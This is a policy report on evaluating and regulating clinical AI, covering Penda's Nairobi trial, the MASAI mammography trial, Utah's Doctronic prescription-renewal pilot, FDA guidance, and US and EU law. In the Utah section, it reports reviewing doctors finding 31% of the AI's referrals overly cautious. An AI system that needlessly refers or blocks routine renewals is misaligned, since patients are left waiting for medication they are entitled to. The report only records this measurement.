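Penda runs 16 clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship see most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses a large language model to check their notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version that gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's audit of 100 cases found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good suggestions.

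The second version checks the notes automatically whenever a clinician finishes an important field. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it, although she can still reject the advice.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It also ran the software for the other half but hid the alerts, so it knew which ones they would have seen. Doctors who did not know which group each clinician was in then rated a sample of 5,666 of the almost 40,000 visits.

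The first month was an induction period, with initial training but no active effort to increase use. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool's advice often arrived too late. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds, and the team stopped it from recommending tests that the clinics did not have.

In March, Penda began coaching clinicians on the tool. Respected colleagues explained its strengths and limitations, and managers tracked how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved. Clinicians saw how they ranked against their peers, and Penda recognised those who used the tool well. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool than among those without it.

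| Type of error | Induction month | Period with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Because Penda assigned clinicians at random, the second column is good evidence that the tool and the coaching together reduced errors. The first column is the best estimate of the tool's effect with basic training alone, but its figures for diagnosis and treatment are small enough to be due to chance.

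The difference between the columns is weaker evidence about coaching, because Penda did not randomise who was coached. By March, clinicians also had faster software, better-chosen alerts and a month's practice. The rise from 4.3% to 12.7% for treatment errors is just short of statistical significance, based on a calculation from the published confidence intervals. Penda could have isolated the effect of coaching by giving the tool to two groups and coaching only one.

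Records of red alerts suggest that the technical fixes and coaching helped. At the start, both groups left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits. After the fixes and the start of coaching, this fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The model had been producing useful alerts that clinicians were not acting on.

But ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts rewards them for agreeing with the AI, whether or not it is right. For diagnosis, the alerts were useful, because reviewers found errors in 46% of visits left at red and 21% of those left at green. For choosing tests, the figures were 29% and 31%, so a red alert did not indicate a mistake. Choosing tests was also the only area where the benefit did not grow after coaching began. A hospital that copies Penda should have reviewers judge a sample of the alerts, then measure both over-reliance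 and under-reliance.

Clinicians may also have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the group with AI Consult, but not in the other group. This is encouraging given concerns about deskilling, though some clinicians may just have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

It is less clear whether patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewing doctors often disagreed with one another about what counted as an error.

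### What the Swedish trial established

The MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Swedish screening normally uses two. In the trial, software scored each scan from 1 to 10, and only scans that scored 10 went to two readers, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard screening.

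*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that interim safety results in 2023 showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading. A separate early analysis found 29% more cancers. Neither result proved that women were better off, because screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening. The final results covered interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of a woman's last round. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI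 and 1.76 without it.

News reports described this as a 12% reduction. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and a gap of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers. AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large tumours and 27% fewer cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, but those figures are based on even fewer cases.

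Screening results that are no worse with AI are still good when radiologists do much less reading. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* also reports no increase in false positives, and that the researchers thought the findings could justify adoption. The case is strongest for programmes like Sweden's, where two radiologists usually read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so there is no second reading to save. The trial also tested only one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0, as *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) notes.

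MASAI could save work without coaching like Penda's partly because the score determined how many people read a scan. The saving did not depend on persuading a busy clinician to reconsider.

### Giving an algorithm authority in stages

A hospital can limit the harm from an unexpected fault by expanding an algorithm's role gradually. For a sepsis alert, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the software does | Test for moving on |
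|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records alerts that nobody on the ward sees | Accuracy and the number of alerts meet limits set in advance |
| Advice to a few users | Alerts nurses on one ward | Alerts arrive in time, and other patients do not wait longer for care |
| Wider advice | Alerts nurses on half the wards, chosen at random | Ill patients get treatment sooner than on the other wards, without a rise in unnecessary antibiotics |
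| Limited independent action | Orders a blood test without waiting for a doctor | Doctors who review every order find no dangerous ones, so they can start reviewing a sample |

The hospital should write the test for each stage before that stage begins, and a pass should apply only to the task and version tested. Software that orders blood tests safely may not be safe at starting antibiotics, and it may have to go back a stage after a major update. Many algorithms should never reach the last stage, because a clinician can act on their advice quickly enough.

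The number of cases in the final test should depend on how much harm an error could do. If reviewers find no dangerous errors in a series of cases, the highest true error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is approximately:

3 ÷ number of cases reviewed

If an algorithm makes no dangerous errors in 100 cases, its true rate of dangerous errors could still be about 3%. After 250 such cases the rate could be 1.2%, and after 1,250 about 0.24%. A 3% error rate might be tolerable for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner.

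The AMA adopted a similar principle in its guidance on agentic AI of 13 October 2026. Kallur reports that the AMA holds that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Providers should first identify the AI's task, its patients and the setting. They should then examine the evidence that it can do the task and what would happen if it failed, reviewing it more rigorously where failure would be more serious. Next they should define what the AI may do and who supervises it, and finally who is accountable. The AMA recommends frequently repeating the steps on evidence and authority, so an algorithm can gain or lose permissions over time.

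The guidance is not binding. It is useful because it ties permission to evidence about a particular task, but the framework as Kallur summarises it does not set numerical thresholds. Each hospital has to set its own, so two hospitals could follow the framework and disagree about whether 250 reviewed cases are enough.

### Utah's test of automated prescription renewals

Utah is trying the last of these stages. On 6 January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs that treat chronic conditions. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The law normally does not allow software to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

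Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals has three phases, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third they check a random sample. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors plan to review 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

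Reports differ on what the 250 covers. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. If it instead means 250 patients across all 190 drugs, the state would get little more than one case per drug on average and could learn almost nothing about the less common ones.

The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. The state has since set up a working group with the board, and the pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

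Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Applied to 1,000 requests, the figures look like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
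| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

A second doctor reviewed the cases in the second row and judged about two-thirds of the renewals appropriate. Counting approval from either doctor as agreement raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. But this review could not have lowered the rate, because the second doctor saw only cases of disagreement. A fairer check would also send some of the 655 agreed cases to a second doctor.

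The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about. They also saw the AI's recommendation before deciding whether to approve it, which makes automation bias more likely. The state has begun an independent review. It would be most useful if outside doctors interviewed a sample of patients and reached their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

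Early safety reports are reassuring but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious incidents and described the disagreements as carrying moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought existing safeguards made harm to ordinary patients unlikely. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so the reports provide little evidence of how safe the AI would be without their approval.

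Utah has changed its pilot while running it. *Healthcare AI*, the state's presentation to the licensing board, lists outside validation of the reported data, stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care, and new terms to clarify liability. Utah has also dropped two drugs from the pilot's drug list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

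On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, in which August AI will authorise refills, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne treatments (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). Intermountain and University of Utah Health have also joined the state's programme, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

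Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI starts new prescriptions, but it covers only eight acne medicines applied to the skin. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent, and for the next 400 in weekly checks afterwards. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% each month. Nolla's pilot is also better set up than Doctronic's was at the start, because Nolla met the licensing board before approval and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

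Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended. Utah's new approvals don't prove her right, since each pilot has its own phases. But the state approved a second refill product while the first was, at the last report, still fully supervised, so the state could not yet draw on any results from unsupervised renewals.

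### What does waiting cost?

Caution also harms patients if the tool works. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. Those figures would imply about 37,500 deaths a year, but the 30% includes people who cannot afford their medicine, whom faster renewals would not help. Utah's AI office said in its early update that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

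That order makes sense for safety, but it means the state can't estimate what patients lose with each month of supervision. The state could find out sooner by randomly offering some patients the AI service and others the usual process, then using pharmacy records to compare how many days each group goes without medicine.

In Penda's trial, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits during the coaching period. Clinicians without it handled 11,217 of the visits in the study, so giving them the tool and the coaching might have prevented about 800 errors. That matters, although many of the errors may have done no lasting harm. But the trial gave Penda good evidence that the combination worked. Penda also learned that the tool had done little to improve treatment in its first month, which it could easily have missed if every clinician had started at once.

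A stepped rollout reduces the harm from waiting because every ward eventually gets the tool, with wards starting at different times in a random order. Suppose a hospital has ten wards, and a new alert would prevent two serious complications a month across all of them if it works, but would cause two a month if it distracts staff from other patients. The table compares three plans over ten months and assumes that the hospital would notice harm and stop after four months.

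| Plan | Complications prevented if the alert works | Complications caused if it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Start on all ten wards | 20 | 8 |
| Add one ward a month | 11 | 2 |
| Wait ten months | 0 | 0 |

The stepped plan keeps more than half of the benefit and avoids three-quarters of the harm. It also lets the hospital compare wards with and without the alert in the same month, so a bad flu season would raise complications in both groups. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that rise could be mistaken for an effect of the alert.

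Some wards may have to wait anyway, because a hospital with two trainers cannot prepare ten wards in a week. Choosing the order at random takes almost no extra work and is fairer than starting with whichever manager asks first.

A stepped rollout addresses both concerns when the outcome is common and appears quickly, such as the time from an alert to treatment. It works badly for rare outcomes. In the example, two complications would have occurred before the hospital stopped, which is far too few to prove that the alert caused them, so the hospital would need to watch for earlier signs, such as delayed care for other patients. Updates to the algorithm during the rollout also confuse the comparison. So does a benefit that grows with practice, because the first wards will have had the most practice by the end.

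A trial that keeps a comparison group throughout is better when the outcome takes years to appear or when the hospital may decide against the tool. MASAI needed two years of follow-up to count interval cancers, and a programme that had moved everyone to AI after ten months would have lost its comparison group. Researchers could assign individual women in MASAI because each scan was read separately. Penda assigned clinicians instead, because a clinician who learns from an alert carries that knowledge to the next patient. For a team alert such as Sepsis Watch, it makes sense to assign whole wards or hospitals.

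Neither design is always necessary. If a good trial has already tested the same version on similar patients in a similar workflow, a hospital can run a short local check and then begin. It would learn little from repeating the trial, and some patients would go without a proven benefit. A two-ward hospital without such a trial can't learn much from its own rollout, but it could join several other hospitals and choose at random which one starts first.

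## What does American law require of hospitals and clinicians?

No general American law requires a hospital to run a silent trial, introduce an algorithm in stages or monitor it for drift. Federal device law mainly regulates developers, although it determines how much evidence a hospital can expect to find when it buys an algorithm. A federal rule against discrimination applies directly to nearly every hospital, and some states have added other duties. Malpractice law applies once a patient has suffered harm.

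### Which software counts as a medical device

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from that definition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes four criteria, all of which software must meet to qualify for the exclusion.

The table applies the criteria to two tools. One, an example from Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, is a calculator that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results. The other is WAVE, the monitoring software that warns nurses when a patient's vital signs are about to become unstable.

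| To escape FDA regulation, the software must | Heart-risk calculator | WAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from a monitor | Meets it | Fails, because it follows repeated readings of vital signs |
| Display or analyse medical information | Meets it | Doubtful |
| Support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Meets it | Doubtful, because it warns of one imminent event |
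| Let the professional review the basis of a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software | Meets it if it shows the factors and where they come from | Probably fails, because the model is complex and time is short |

Small changes to a tool can make it a regulated device. According to Arnall Golden Gregory, the heart-risk calculator would become one if its developer added unvalidated inputs or used it to predict an imminent event. The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, so a similar calculator for patients could still be a device.

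The fourth criterion, that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, ought to keep most black-box software under FDA regulation, since a clinician cannot review reasoning that nobody can follow. But the FDA's 2022 guidance suggested that developers could help clinicians do so by describing the software's method, data and validation in plain language. A developer might argue that such a description is enough even for a neural network. Clinicians would then have an account of how the software was built and tested instead of reasons for its recommendations. That is defensible for choosing a product but gives a nurse little help with a single patient.

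A sepsis alert that works from ordinary hospital records is a borderline case. It may not process medical images or signals, but it looks like a medical device because it predicts an imminent crisis, often by a method that nurses cannot follow. Hospitals used sepsis alerts for years before the FDA first authorised an AI tool for sepsis in 2024, so a hospital should not assume that the FDA has reviewed an alert just because it is widely used.

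### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on the four criteria on 6 January 2026. The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

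Suppose software recommends only one antibiotic because the patient is allergic to all the usual alternatives. Under the old guidance, the developer might have needed FDA clearance, or might have added drugs that no doctor would choose in order to avoid it. The new policy fixes this problem, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA left developers to decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". The developer therefore makes the first judgement about whether its own product needs review.

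Covington also describes a new radiology example. Software that drafts a summary and a specific diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings may avoid enforcement if a health professional checks the result. The software must not analyse the scan itself, and it must base its diagnostic recommendations on well-understood and accepted sources.

The FDA also stopped treating support for time-critical decisions as a reason for software to fail the third criterion. National Law Review notes that the agency had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition to change them. Software for urgent decisions can still fail the fourth criterion, because a nurse with two minutes to act has little time to review the basis for a recommendation.

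The new policy lets more products that give a single recommendation reach hospitals without FDA review. Clinicians who see one recommendation have less to weigh than those who see several, and the evidence on automation bias suggests that some will accept it too readily. A product under enforcement discretion may still legally be a device, and the FDA could change its policy.

A hospital should therefore ask the developer to state in writing whether a product has FDA authorisation, is a device that the FDA has chosen not to pursue, or falls outside the definition of a device. The answer also affects what the hospital must report. Hospitals must notify both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days of deaths that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, and must notify the manufacturer of serious injuries. These duties do not apply to software that the Cures Act excludes,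 so its failures may never reach a federal database.

### What clearance tells a hospital

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices, according to ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests medical equipment. The American Hospital Association says more than 96% of AI devices were cleared under section 510(k), which requires a developer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (24x7 Magazine, *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*).

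Clearance means that the FDA has reviewed the developer's evidence for a stated use. The public summary usually gives that use and often describes the test data, so a committee can check whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own. But a developer can show substantial equivalence without proving that patients live longer or recover sooner. Software that prioritises brain scans can meet the standard by detecting bleeding as well as an older product does, even if radiologists do not report the scans any faster.

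Clearance also covers only the stated use. A hospital goes beyond what the FDA reviewed if it uses an adult stroke tool on children or lets staff delay a scan because of a low score. The hospital's version of a tool may differ from the one the FDA first reviewed, because the FDA can approve a developer's plan for future changes in advance and the developer can then make those changes without a new application. Before signing a contract, a hospital should ask for that plan and for notice of every change made under it.

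A cleared product can also perform differently in different hospitals. In December 2026 ECRI announced that the FDA had hired it to measure how AI devices perform in use. ECRI plans to analyse 12 months of data from hospitals across the country, publish the results on a public dashboard and test some devices in its own laboratory. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the results won't be ready for hospitals that have to choose products now. The project could later give small hospitals pooled results that they can't produce themselves, if ECRI includes small hospitals and identifies the software version behind each result.

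### Who should watch a device after sale?

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on whether such devices need a different approach. In it, the FDA requests early advice, changes no policy, and leaves open whether it already has the legal powers it would need. Comments closed on 19 October.

Generative AI is hard to test because it can receive almost any question and return almost any answer. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), from an association of regulatory specialists, quotes the FDA discussion paper's point that this range may be too large for the usual tests on a representative sample. The FDA is considering an alternative modelled on how the medical profession assesses doctors. The profession cannot test a doctor on every patient she might meet, so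 it tests her knowledge and reasoning and then supervises her practice. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) describes this "competency-based approach" and concludes that it would almost certainly require new legislation.

The comparison with doctors is limited because a language model's errors need not resemble human errors. An examiner can assume that a doctor who reasons well about one kind of pneumonia will not make a bizarre mistake about a similar one, but nobody can safely assume that about a language model. A model that scored well on an examination would therefore still need close monitoring after sale.

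Medmarc's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists proposals for repeated benchmark tests, routine review by clinicians, and techniques for detecting a decline in performance. It also reports that the FDA did not expect developers to do all of this work and named health-care institutions, insurers and standards bodies as possible participants.

Providers objected to taking on much of that role. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on the closing date (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled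 medical devices*, 2026). In a statement, the American Medical Association called for oversight that matches a product's risk and still supports responsible innovation.

These positions continue an argument from the previous year, when the FDA asked how to measure AI devices in everyday use. Hospitals and medical groups agreed that someone should monitor the devices but considered it the manufacturers' job, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to deal with hospitals' lack of money and technical staff. Its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) also criticised gaps in oversight after clearance and the categories the FDA uses for reports of harm.

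Manufacturers mostly wanted to keep the current system. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, opposes new monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk and has separately asked that the FDA remain the only federal regulator of AI devices. Industry groups told the FDA in the earlier round that its existing quality-system rules were enough, as RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* (2026) reports. MDMA, a smaller manufacturers' association, argued that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may need no monitoring after sale.

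MDMA's argument is weak, because a locked model can still drift. A model that retrains itself can fail in more ways, which supports extra checks on that model but does not support exempting locked ones.

A developer is better placed than a hospital to compare results across hospitals, but it usually cannot learn which patients turned out to be ill unless hospitals tell it. A workable rule would require the developer to collect and analyse results across hospitals, and each hospital to report outcomes and check its own settings. The FDA would have trouble imposing the hospitals' duties because it has limited authority over how they practise medicine.

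The agency has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Even if it acts on them, its rules would not cover all the AI that hospitals use, because it oversees only software that counts as a device, as Bettelheim points out.

### The federal duty to prevent discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The law covers nearly every hospital and most clinicians, because they accept Medicare or Medicaid. In 2024 the health department's Office for Civil Rights finalised a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, that applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term includes any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a neural network to a paper flowchart, whether or not the FDA regulates it.

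Under the rule, a provider must not discriminate through its use of these tools. Two further duties took effect on 1 May 2025. A provider must make ongoing reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

Because so many algorithms use age or sex, the duty to identify tools covers most of a hospital's inventory. The office regards race as a more suspect input than age, which often has a sound clinical purpose. But a hospital that checked only lists of inputs would miss some of the worst problems. The cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was biased against Black patients although it did not use race. The general prohibition on discrimination still applies to such tools.

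The rule sets no fixed test of reasonable effort. When it finalised the rule, the office said that it would consider factors such as these:

- the provider's size and resources;
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended or had adapted it;
- whether the developer had given it information about possible discrimination;
- whether it had a process for evaluating its tools.

In January 2025 the office suggested that providers could also search the research literature, ask vendors for information, write policies, train staff and have people review the tools' output.

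The provider's size matters because subgroups are small. Suppose a large hospital tests a sepsis alert on 400 ill patients, 80 of whom are Black. The alert catches 272 of the 320 other patients, or 85%, but only 48 of the 80 Black patients, or 60%. Its overall sensitivity is 80%, so the hospital would see the problem only by separating the groups. The estimate for Black patients has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to justify action. A small hospital with 40 ill patients a year might have eight Black patients among them, and its margin would be about 34 points, which makes a single year of its own results almost useless for this purpose.

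For a small hospital, reasonable effort probably means asking the developer for results by patient group and joining other hospitals to pool data. Now that ONC has dropped the model cards, the hospital has to request those results through its contract with the developer. Asking also creates a record of the hospital's effort, even if the developer refuses.

Reducing the risk can be harder than finding it. In the example, the hospital could lower the alert threshold for Black patients only, but treating patients differently by race carries its own legal risk. The hospital would be safer asking the developer to correct the model, or adding a routine check for all patients whom the alert tends to miss.

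Physicians have complained that the duty falls on the wrong party. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the AMA, said in 2024 that if an algorithm causes discrimination, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now", according to Law360. That overstates the rule, which also applies to hospitals and clinics and requires reasonable efforts, not perfect results. But he was right that developers that receive no federal health money usually have no duty under it. When the health department proposed the rule, it said that a provider is still responsible for its actions even if it did not design the algorithm or know how it works, according to AAPM, the association of medical physicists.

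The rule appears to remain in force. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider regulation's protections for gender identity in October 2025 but left in place the duty to check algorithms for other kinds of discrimination. When ONC removed the model cards a year later, it cited the federal rule against discrimination as one of the remaining safeguards.

Enforcement is less certain. The office can investigate complaints and ultimately seek to cut off federal funds, and patients can sue under Section 1557. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which involve practices that look neutral but harm one group more than others. Most algorithmic bias is of that kind. A hospital may therefore face little federal pressure now, but a later administration could investigate more actively, and old test results would then be useful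 evidence.

### California's AB 1979

California's AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, addresses clinicians' freedom to disagree with software. It applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, which legislators narrowed considerably between April and July 2026.

| Version | Main requirements |
|---|---|
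| 9 April | No use of AI for tasks that replace a licensed professional's judgement |
| 23 April | No clinical decision may rest solely on the software's output, and a professional must exercise independent judgement before approving a decision based on it |
| 2 July | Providers must take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals keep the ability to exercise independent judgement, and may not use AI to perform licensed clinical functions independently |

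The first row comes from the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) and the second from the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A later Medical Board paper covers the July text, and CalMatters' bill digest explains the ban on independent AI.

Under the 23 April text, a hospital would have broken the law whenever a decision rested on an alert alone, even if the alert was right. It would also have had to ensure that clinicians actually used independent judgement, which is very hard to prove from a record that shows only a click. The July text instead requires the hospital to protect clinicians' ability to use that judgement. A nurse may still accept an alert without much thought, but the hospital must give her a real chance to question it.

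The California Hospital Association had written to legislators in May, opposing the bill unless they amended it and arguing that AI tools assist clinicians and save lives (Farouk, 2026, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*). The narrower duty is easier to follow but gives patients less protection from automation bias.

Reasonable steps would probably include a written right to override the software, enough time to examine the patient, and access to the information behind a recommendation where the developer can supply it. Penda's practice of ranking clinicians by how many red alerts they left unresolved would be hard to defend in California, because it pressures them to agree with the software.

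The ban on independent AI goes further than the duty to preserve judgement. Only licensed professionals may prescribe drugs, so a California clinic probably could not lawfully run the later phases of Utah's pilot, in which software renews prescriptions before any doctor sees them. Autonomous retinal screening is a harder case, because a clinician usually orders the test and decides what to do next. A clinic should ask its lawyers before January whether the software is performing a function that the law reserves for a licensed person.

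According to CalMatters' digest, the state's medical boards have jurisdiction over a physician who breaks the law, and the relevant licensing board can ask a court for an order to stop a violation.

### Other state duties and a vetoed bill

AB 1979 does not specify what happens to a nurse whose manager objects when she overrides software. AB 2575 would have addressed this directly, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), the bill declared that workers who provide direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgement, and it would have prohibited employers from retaliating against them.

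A California legislative analysis describes another provision, which would have stopped a developer or hospital from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software broke the link between the software and the injury. That would have weakened the kind of defence that succeeded in Alabama, where the developer's licence left final decisions to doctors. Because of the veto, developers and hospitals can still make that argument in California. But a hospital that punishes a nurse for overriding an alert may struggle to show that it took reasonable steps under AB 1979.

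Another California bill, SB 503, deals with biased algorithms. Its 2025 text resembled the federal rule but also covered developers. It would require developers and the providers that use their tools to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce foreseeable bias, and would require providers to monitor the tools regularly. Sharing the duty would answer part of Ehrenfeld's complaint. AB 1979 changed a great deal in a few months, so hospitals should plan around SB 503's final wording rather than its 2025 text.

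Since 2025 California has also required providers to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their care, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The exception encourages review, but a busy doctor who wants to avoid the disclaimer may only glance at the message.

Texas relies much more on disclosure than California, which requires hospitals to protect clinicians' room to disagree with an algorithm. Under Texas laws that took effect in September 2025 and January 2026, clinicians may use AI in diagnosis if they act within their licence and review the records it creates. The laws also require providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, though in an emergency they can do so afterwards. Disclosure is cheaper to comply with and respects the patient's interest in knowing, but a patient who learns that an algorithm flagged her for sepsis can do very little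 to check it. A hospital group with sites in both states could sensibly adopt both duties everywhere, because they don't conflict.

### Can federal law override the states?

Congress can override state AI laws, but attempts have so far failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to propose a federal law to replace many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so California hospitals must follow AB 1979 from January unless a court or Congress intervenes.

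Bill Cassidy, the physician who chairs the Senate health committee, has released a draft bill on health-care AI called the PATIENT AI Act. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026), it would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and which ONC oversees, let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, and create a route to payment for AI tools. The committee took comments until 1 December. The draft is meant to create a uniform federal approach to reviewing these products, which would not necessarily displace state rules on how hospitals use them. Hospitals should check any bill that follows for an explicit clause on state law.

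Under existing device law, a state generally cannot impose safety requirements on a device that differ from, or add to, specific federal requirements for it. A developer might invoke this rule against a state that demanded extra testing of an FDA-approved product. The argument would be weaker against AB 1979, which regulates what a hospital allows its clinicians to do rather than the device itself. It is also weak for most AI devices, because 510(k) clearance usually imposes few requirements specific to the product. The rule does not apply to software that the Cures Act excludes from the definition of a device.

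## What do European and other rules require?

European Union law regulates hospitals' use of AI more directly than American federal law does, although many of the EU's rules will not apply until 2027 or 2028. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in every industry, calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". A hospital that buys a sepsis alert is therefore a deployer.

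A hospital also becomes a provider under the Act if it develops a high-risk algorithm itself, substantially modifies someone else's, or gives a general product a high-risk purpose, for example by setting up an ordinary chatbot to diagnose patients. It then takes on the developer's heavier duties, including technical documentation and a quality management system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original developer to help by disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But the developer has no such duty if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A hospital that ignores this restriction could have a developer's duties without the documents it needs to meet them.

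### What the AI Act will ask of hospitals

The main duties apply to high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if European device law requires an independent body to assess the device before sale. The law requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so most black-box clinical algorithms sold in Europe will be high-risk.

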